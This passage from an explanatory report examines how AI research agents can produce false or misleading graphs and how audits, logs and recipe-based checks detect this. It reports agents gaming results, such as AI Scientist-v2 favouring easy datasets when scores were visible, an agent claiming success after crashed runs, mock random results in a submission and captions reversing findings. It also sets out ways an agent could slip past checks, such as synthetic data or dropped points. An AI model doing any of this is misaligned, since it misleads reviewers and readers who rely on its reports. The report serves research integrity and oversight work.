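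Two other tests gave less worrying results. When the researchers offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, they found no sign that either system chose the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure came first in its instructions. When choosing datasets, it also tended to pick from the top of the list, whatever their difficulty. AI Scientist-v2, however, favoured easy datasets when it could see the best known score on each. They made up 47.1 per cent of its choices, compared with 18.0 per cent when it could not see the scores.

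### How much the logs and code helped

Shah's team then tested whether an AI auditor could detect these faults. For each kind of fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
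|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Choosing results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the papers, the auditor was about as accurate as guessing, which would be right half the time. Adding logs and code greatly improved its accuracy for all four faults, but the researchers added both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

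The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor's instructions named the fault to look for. The systems had not produced any data leakage themselves, so the researchers inserted it by editing the code and logs. An inserted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. But the model dates from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

As with the image detectors, most warnings would be false if faults were rare. At these overall rates, fewer than one warning in four would be correct if one paper in ten had a fault.

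### Code that runs a different experiment

Code can run properly but carry out the wrong experiment, so checking the numbers is not enough. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 attempts by an agent to reproduce well-known machine-learning methods. A written contract for each attempt set out the required data, method, comparisons and results. The agent got 93 per cent of the experiments to run, but 17 of the 30 attempts had at least one fault.

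- PEGASUS is a model for summarising text, and its strength comes from extensive earlier training. The agent could not download the trained version, so it trained a new one from scratch on 50,000 examples. The new model did worse than the rivals that PEGASUS should have beaten.
- PPO is a method for training programs by trial and error. All nine runs on tasks that need smooth, continuous movements crashed. The agent's report still claimed success on such tasks, on the strength of a simple balancing game with only two moves.
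- DDIM generates images, and its main advantage is being faster than an older method called DDPM. The agent never ran DDPM, so it had no evidence about which was faster.

A graph of the PEGASUS results could show true values from logged runs, with the correct labels on both axes, even if the training code didn't match the method in the paper. An auditor would find the mismatch only by comparing the two.

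Sixteen of the 17 faulty attempts were incomplete, often because the hardware was inadequate. One contract allowed only a laptop graphics processor and 18 hours of computing. Yu and colleagues recorded a changed protocol, or a failure to carry out the core method or comparison, in 11 attempts. Those 11 are a better guide to how often working code departs from the described experiment, though one may have been caused by unstable training.

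Some of the other faults were false alarms. The checker rejected the numerical results of one attempt only because the result file had an unexpected name. In another, it missed the accuracy scores because they were labelled "acc". Both attempts had other faults, so the total of 17 doesn't change.

The published account of the checker is also inconsistent. Yu and colleagues write that it compares the agent's numbers with the original results, but the algorithm in their appendix only checks that the expected datasets and methods appear in the file. They also give two different descriptions of the fault in one attempt, which involved a method that looks up documents before answering. The individual cases are therefore more useful than the exact counts.

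### The Agents4Science audits

The organisers of Agents4Science published code audits by Claude Code alongside the submissions. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report that the conference received 315 submissions, reviewed the 253 complete ones and accepted 48. They describe automatic checks for invented references and for hidden instructions to AI reviewers, but don't explain whether or how the code audits affected the decisions.

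The audits rate the risk that the code does not support the paper. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 53, a study of how AI agents respond to misinformation, rates the risk low because the code appears to reproduce the reported statistics from the supplied data. Agents4Science rates the risk medium for submission 197, a simulation of agent societies, because the code looks functional but experimental data are missing. Its *Audit Summary* for submission 213 rates the risk high for that paper on investment in office buildings, where Claude Code found an error in the evaluation code and no experimental outputs.

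Submission 295, on the search for new catalysts (materials that speed up chemical reactions), received the worst rating, critical. The paper reported that GPT-4 had proposed more than 250 metal alloys and that quantum-mechanical calculations had found 82 per cent of them stable. According to the Agents4Science audit, the code contained no working version of those calculations. It used random numbers instead, which a comment in the code described as mock results for demonstration.

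The random numbers don't explain the paper's results either. One function drew each alloy's distance from stability at random between 0 and 0.2 electronvolts, and the paper counted an alloy as stable below 0.05. About 25 per cent of alloys would pass that test, but the paper reported 82 per cent.

The data for the paper's figures were in two ready-made files, which the plotting code could turn into graphs. No code in the submission could have produced the files, and there were no folders from completed calculations. Matching the plotted points to a file would not have revealed this problem. Claude Code concluded that the results came from somewhere else, possibly other code, manual calculation or fabrication, and recommended asking the authors for the original outputs.

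Two of Claude Code's inferences are unsound. It took values with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, but programs often save ordinary results that way. It also inferred that nobody had ever run the main program, because a line loading a necessary library came at the end, but running the file directly would have loaded the library in time. The missing calculations are strong evidence even without these two clues.

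Other audits contain more obvious mistakes. The audit of submission 197 is dated 2024, although the conference took place in October 2025. The Agents4Science audit of *BadScientist* includes the claim that GPT-5 does not exist, but GPT-5 was one of the conference's three AI reviewers.

### Missing files and expensive reruns

Dong and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on what an audit can cover. They checked 36 papers accepted for the STAI-X 2026 conference, which were not selected for being AI-written. AI agents had up to 30 minutes for each of 74 figures and 59 tables, and people approved every request to the authors. A person compared each new plot with the published one, because the researchers did not rely on an agent to judge whether two graphs matched.

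The agents obtained fresh output for only 48 of the 133 figures and tables. They lacked the time or resources to fully reproduce 68 of the 133, though they could sometimes run a smaller version. Checking by hand is also slow. *Artisan* (2026), which presents an agent for this work, cites reports that people need eight to ten hours to evaluate the code and data behind one paper.

The audit led to 20 requests to authors about ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. The conference closed all 20, but in six cases the agent had recommended closure after confirming that the missing code had been added, without fully reproducing the result. The *FabScore* auditor faced similar gaps and could not settle more than a quarter of the claims it examined.

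Even a successful run may prove little, because a script can rebuild a table from numbers that the authors saved earlier, without repeating the experiment. In one STAI-X paper, the authors instructed auditors to do this. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit three times with those instructions, the agent followed them each time and did not rerun the experiments. In a repeat without the instructions, it traced the values back to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

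### Invented data and altered logs

An execution log begins when the program starts, so it can't show where the input data came from. In the worked example, an agent might generate mock medical records, save them under the name of a real dataset and delete the script that made them. If the agent then started the fifteen runs, the log would correctly record that each run loaded a file with the right name.

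An auditor can check a public dataset by comparing the file with the publisher's copy. New laboratory measurements have no such copy, so the auditor would need the instrument's records or a repeat of the measurement.

Logs are also easy to alter because they are usually text files. Shah's team edited logs by hand to create some of their test cases. Someone who wanted a false curve could do the same, or have an agent write a plausible log for runs that never happened. So a consistent log is good evidence against a careless mistake by an agent, but much weaker evidence against deliberate fraud.

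A rerun is harder to fake, but it only tests whether the code gives the reported result. If the input data are invented, a rerun will reproduce the false graph.

### When auditors disagree

Two audits of the same files can reach different conclusions. Dong and colleagues ran their audit three times on 39 figures and tables from the ten papers with problems, and the agent judged that 22, 25 and 21 of them needed action from the authors. In a separate check after the authors had replied, the agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the code.

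A much larger project had the same difficulty. In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised an effort to reproduce about 2,200 papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference, with the help of AI agents. Plushcap's *what we learned by reproducing 2200 papers from icml* reports that independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. The project confirmed some errors, including a method whose code did not match its mathematical description, but later review found that some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Dong and colleagues describe one that the organisers withdrew because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

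Auditors should therefore report what they checked, and the authors should have a chance to reply before anyone accuses them of fabrication. A specific finding, such as five typed values that don't match a result file, is easier for a second person to confirm than a general verdict that the code "cannot reproduce the paper".

### What publishers require in late 2026

Rules about the text of a paper are more widely known than rules about the code behind it, but the rules about text would rarely expose a false graph.

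In 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover comments from a model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, a peer-reviewed publication must accept an author's new papers before they can go on arXiv, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

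The rule could catch an agent that left a note about placeholder results in the manuscript, but it would miss the curve in the worked example, where the placeholders are in the plotting script and the paper looks finished. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could enforce them on a large scale.

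Conferences differ in how much AI writing they allow, sometimes within the same event. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS (2026) requires substantially human-written text and limits AI to copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2025) was more permissive for research papers, welcoming any suitable tool and asking authors to describe their use of language models that were an important part of the method. ICLR also adopted policies on language models for 2026, citing the models' tendency to invent facts.

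The rules on code are closer to an audit. NeurIPS authors describe their experimental procedures and computing resources in a submission checklist, which the *Main Track Handbook* links to the conference's code of ethics. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* goes further and asks which figures and tables the code reproduces and what restrictions apply to the data. In 2026, MLSys, a conference on computer systems for machine learning, used an agent to check authors' code and then their corrections. For some papers, the agent read training logs that the authors supplied instead of repeating the training.

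STAI-X had the strictest procedure of these. Authors filled in a row for every figure and table in the main text, giving the command that produces it, the expected output, the running time and how closely a rerun should match. The conference did not include a paper in its proceedings until the authors had dealt with any open problems.

### Whether logs should be compulsory

Shah's team argue that journals and conferences should require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Their main evidence is that the auditor improved from 51 to 74 per cent. Logs are also the only record of discarded experiments, which the paper and final code can leave out.

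Bianchi and colleagues recommend a milder measure, a detailed checklist of what people and AI systems did at each stage of the research. Agents4Science required one, and in 23.3 per cent of submissions the authors attributed at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage to AI. Reviewers can use the checklist to identify papers that may need a closer look, but it is not evidence that a particular experiment took place.

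The practical objections to compulsory logs are about privacy, cost and fairness. Logs and data may contain confidential information, such as medical records. Dong and colleagues don't oppose compulsory logs, but they warn against treating every failed reproduction as the authors' fault. Their agents obtained no new output for 85 figures and tables, but 68 of these needed no action from the authors because the cause was a limit such as restricted data or a long running time.

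Asking authors to explain such limits can also let them steer an auditor away from a problem, as the case of the hidden threshold shows. In the repeated audits, the agent called for action from the authors in 71.8 per cent of assessments when the checklists were blank, and in 58.1 per cent when it had their completed checklists. Some of that reduction came from legitimate explanations.

The case for compulsory logs is stronger for AI-written papers than for research in general, because a research agent works on a computer and can save a record of every run automatically. Most authors would therefore have little extra work. Reading the logs would take more effort. The repeated STAI-X audits with completed checklists took a median of 40 minutes per paper, and a conference would still need people to check the findings.

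## Can a writing system be built so that graphs cannot be invented?

A writing system can make it very hard for an agent to plot typed-in values by having a program fetch every number from a stored result. It can't ensure that the stored result is genuine, that it comes from the right run, or that the agent has shown all the results. The agent can also still write a false caption, because a caption can be false without containing any numbers.

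Engineers who favour this approach argue that building rules into the system works better than giving agents instructions. Agents have invented experiments even when told in capital letters not to. A built-in rule removes the opportunity, for example by blocking any edit that adds a number no stored result supports. The best test so far supports this argument as it applies to numbers in a paper's text, but nobody appears to have run a similar test on graphs.

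### How AI Scientist-v2 draws its graphs

The developers of AI Scientist-v2 published its code and prompts, so outsiders can examine its safeguards in detail. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) explains that the experiment code saves its results to files. A language model then writes one script that draws all the graphs for the paper. The model receives summaries of the experiments and the paths to the result files, and its prompt requires the script to load the data from those paths. Each graph has its own block of code, so a missing file prevents only one graph from being drawn.

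The software writer codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* quotes the code behind this step. The model never receives the stored results, and a filter also removes the headline scores from the summaries. Codepointer thinks the model can't rewrite these numbers because it can't read them.

Before plotting, the system also runs the winning code from each stage of experiments three times with different seeds, which should expose a result that depended on luck. After the paper is complete, a vision-language model checks an image of each figure from the PDF against its caption and the sentences that refer to it.

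All of these safeguards have gaps. The prompt allows the script to load data from files or copy them from the summaries. If a summary contains numbers, the model can copy them wrongly. If the filter has removed them, the prompt tells the model to copy numbers it doesn't have, and agents often invent missing information.

Hiding the results also stops the model from altering them, but not from making up new ones. A script with the worked example's planned curve typed into it would still run. The prompt forbids this ("do NOT hallucinate data"), but the system's structure doesn't prevent it. An instruction is easy to mistake for a structural rule. For example, codepointer says the system can't settle on a research idea without first searching the literature, but the quoted line only tells the model that it "should" search.

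The three reruns repeat any fault in the code, such as mock data or a wrong formula. They would also be nearly identical if the experiment code set its own seed, because that seed would override the new ones. The final image check has no access to the stored results, so it is unlikely to catch an invented curve.

Simpler faults also get through. Lu and colleagues report that one of the system's common failures is putting the same figure in both the main text and the appendix, although the prompts tell the model to remove duplicates.

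### Wrong captions in the accepted paper

In 2025 the developers submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop on ideas that had not worked. One scored high enough to be accepted, but the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. That paper found that an extra penalty during training did not help a neural network solve new arithmetic expressions.

Yamada and colleagues then checked the paper against its code and found several mismatches between the graphs and their descriptions:

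- The text and a caption give a test accuracy of about 84 per cent, but the graph only reaches 40 per cent. A later graph of a similar experiment does reach 84, so the first one probably cuts off the end of training.
- One caption describes validation accuracy falling as the expressions get harder. The graph shows validation loss, a measure of error, going up. The message is much the same, but the caption names the wrong quantity.
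- Another caption promises results for different rates of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The graph shows only the best setting.
- A fourth caption describes two models as similarly accurate, one with a component called attention and one without. In the graph, the model with attention scores 100 per cent and clearly beats the other.

The fourth error is the most serious because it reverses a finding. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the conclusion in the main text influenced the caption, which would fit the evidence that models tend to describe the expected graph rather than the one shown. The perfect score is also doubtful evidence, because about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between training and testing, and further tests suggested that the task was too easy.

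None of these faults is an invented data point, so the system may have kept the plotted values real. But the image check, which is meant to catch captions like these, missed them. The two workshop reviews that the developers had permission to publish don't mention them either. The check used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a current one would probably catch more.

### Recomputing every number

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), a newer tool, checks numbers while the agent is writing. The agent must attach a recipe to each number it adds or changes. The recipe is a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw results. In the worked example, the recipe for the result at 1,600 training examples would add up the correct answers from the three runs and divide by 75.

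After each edit, a program reruns the recipe without using a language model. The number passes only if

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here r is the recipe's result, v is the value in the paper and d is the number of decimal places. The recipe gives 56/75, or 0.7467. A value of 0.75 differs from this by 0.0033, which is within the limit of 0.005. The invented value of 0.86 differs by 0.1133 and fails.

Two more rules make cheating harder. The recipe must read a data file that existed before the writing session began and has not changed since, so the writing agent can't create a file to support its number. The recipe also must not contain the value from the paper or round its own result.

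To test the tool, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 wrong numbers in 24 draft papers, with at most six in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to an AI review.

| What the writing agent had | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The rules, and a check it could choose to run | 2.96 | 6.6 |
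| Random refusals of its edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| An automatic check that reported errors after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| An automatic check that blocked bad edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| A program that inserted each number from its recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

This is the most direct evidence that structure works better than instructions. The optional and automatic checks used the same program and rules, but the optional check left almost as many errors as no check at all. With the automatic check, the agent corrected every flattering error, even when prompted to keep the paper's results favourable.

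The advantage may be smaller with other models. With the optional check, Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven planted errors and Opus 5.5 left none, though Opus revised only eight papers. Nguyen and Bagci didn't test either model without a check, so it's unclear whether the optional check helped.

The planted errors were also easy to catch, because each number already had a correct recipe. A harder test used 300 numbers that agents had added or changed during ordinary revisions. People recomputed 122 of these, including every one that looked doubtful, and found 16 errors. The recipe check caught 14 of them. In one of the two misses, the recipe counted 14 data series when only 12 were distinct. The check also wrongly flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers, according to the labels of two AI auditors.

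An automatic check can also fail without anyone noticing. In early versions of PaperAnchor, a check that timed out did nothing, and the session looked as if it had passed. The default time limit in Claude Code is 60 seconds, and one test paper needed about 80. The researchers raised the limit for their experiments and now advise users to keep a log of the check's decisions.

PaperAnchor reads the paper's source text, where an ordinary graph appears only as a reference to an image file. It would reject a sentence that gave an accuracy of 0.86, but it would not detect the same value plotted on the curve.

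### Drawing graphs from the same recipes

*Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), a second system from the same researchers, extends the recipes to graphs. It divides the writing among 30 agents. One agent writes the recipes, and another writes code that draws each graph from their results. A program then checks text size, colours and overlapping labels, and a vision-language model judges whether the graph conveys its message.

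The system also keeps a list of the claims the paper may make, each with its evidence and scope. A claim that one method is clearly better than another needs a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05. A claim about "all" settings needs a count of the settings where it holds.

In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised eight false alarms. The largest group concerned page layout, not data. One of the more relevant errors was a vertical axis that started at 50 and exaggerated a drop. Recomputing the values would not have caught this, because they were correct.

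Two people then audited two papers by Scientist Crew and three by a single Claude Code agent. They found no errors among 260 numbers in Scientist Crew's papers and one among 358 in the single agent's. The single agent made so few errors that the audit can't show whether Scientist Crew's extra checks helped.

Overstated claims were more common. One Scientist Crew abstract stated that wrong labels reduce the accuracy of linear classifiers, but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. On the two tasks that both systems attempted, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although Scientist Crew generated about ninety times as much text as the other system to produce its papers.

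In response, Nguyen and Bagci made the system list what a study had not tested. Its auditing agent then caught four of the five exaggerated claims in the audited papers, up from three. This is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the new rules after seeing those five errors.

### Tying conclusions to experiments

A graph can have correct values and still describe an experiment that nobody ran. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI Scientist-v2, which proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it.

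The XCIENTIST system records which sources each idea came from, which code implements each design and which experiments each conclusion is based on. Before an experiment starts, a written contract sets out the comparisons to make and the files the experiment must produce. Separate agents check the output before the project moves on, and failed checks stay on record.

Wang and colleagues audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. The table shows the totals of their counts for the link between experiments and conclusions, the link that matters most for graphs.

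| System | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Claims the audit could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 |

The systems differ mainly in the claims that the audit could not verify. XCIENTIST's records made its conclusions much easier to check, but the counts are too small to show that it makes fewer false claims. EvoScientist had no confirmed mismatches. The same team built XCIENTIST and designed the audit, so XCIENTIST's records were likely to suit the audit's questions.

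The records can also keep a conclusion from going beyond its evidence. XCIENTIST designed a memory system for AI agents that raised a question-answering score from 0.306 to 0.391. It had no tests with certain parts of the design removed, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the whole system rather than to any one part.

*ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes applied mathematics papers and similarly checks its own reasoning. Its agent repeatedly looks for gaps in its logic, algebraic errors and hidden assumptions before a person reads the proof. ReasFlow scored highest overall when an AI reviewer compared its papers with those of other systems on nine dimensions, and Gemini 3 Pro consistently gave it perfect scores. Such scores are poor evidence that a graph matches its data, because AI reviewers miss most contradictions involving figures.

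### What checks on the finished image miss

Ding and colleagues object in their survey of research agents that automated checks of finished charts mostly test whether a chart is readable and plausible. The checks don't recompute the plotted values. One workflow in the survey draws a chart, inspects the image and revises the code. It can catch illegible text or a chart that doesn't suit its message, but a neat chart of the wrong numbers would pass.

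Captions have a similar problem. The same family of models often writes and judges the caption, and the judge scores how helpful it is to a reader, so a fluent caption that gets the trend wrong can score well. Asking a model to read the values back from the image is not yet a reliable solution, because models sometimes invent answers about things a chart doesn't show.

The objection applies to AI Scientist-v2's image check, as the captions in the accepted paper illustrate. It is less of a problem for Scientist Crew, whose graphs get their values from recipes before any model reads the image. A simpler safeguard would be a program that compares the values a script passes to the plotting software with those in the result file, without reading the image. The image check would then only have to look for faults such as a misleading axis.

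### The worked example in such a system

Suppose that the agent in the worked example had to use a system that combined these ideas.

1. When the fifteen runs finish, a program records a digital fingerprint of every result file, so that any later change will show.
2. The agent writes a recipe for the mean accuracy at each of the five training-set sizes.
3. The plotting function accepts the names of recipes but not numbers. If a recipe fails because a run is missing, its point stays blank.
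4. Any claim that accuracy depends on the amount of data needs a statistical test.

The agent could no longer draw the planned curve, because no recipe would return 0.86. It would also have trouble claiming that accuracy rises with more data, because a standard test of the difference between 100 and 1,600 training examples gives a p-value of about 0.71. The system would still allow three other kinds of false graph.

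The agent could fill the result file with synthetic data. If it trained the classifier on mock medical records, the results would already be in the file when the program took its fingerprints, and every recipe would pass. To prevent this, the system would also have to check the dataset, which is practical mainly for public data.

A recipe can also read the wrong run. A recipe that used only the best seed at 800 examples would pass, as would one that read the training accuracy. Using the same code for all five points would at least stop the agent from treating one size differently. PaperAnchor also requires a one-line description of what each recipe calculates, which a reviewer could compare with the caption.

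Favourable selection is the easiest of the three. Leaving out the points at 400 and 1,600 examples produces a rising curve, and every remaining mean would pass. An agent could often do this even if more data had no effect. Five different means can fall in 120 orders, all equally likely when the differences are pure chance. Only one of these orders rises at every step, but in 78 of them, or 65 per cent, the agent can get a rising curve by dropping two of the means.

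A dated specification would prevent this if the system refused to draw a graph without all five sizes. A fixed rule can do the same for example images. Two studies that Nguyen and Bagci gave to Scientist Crew chose the images by percentile, so the agent couldn't pick the most flattering ones. Neither safeguard would stop an agent from repeating the whole experiment and keeping the best set of results. To prevent that, the system would need a log of every run, kept where the agent couldn't edit it.

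All these safeguards also depend on who controls the computer. Someone who controls it and wants a false graph can switch off the check, or edit the result files before the program fingerprints them.
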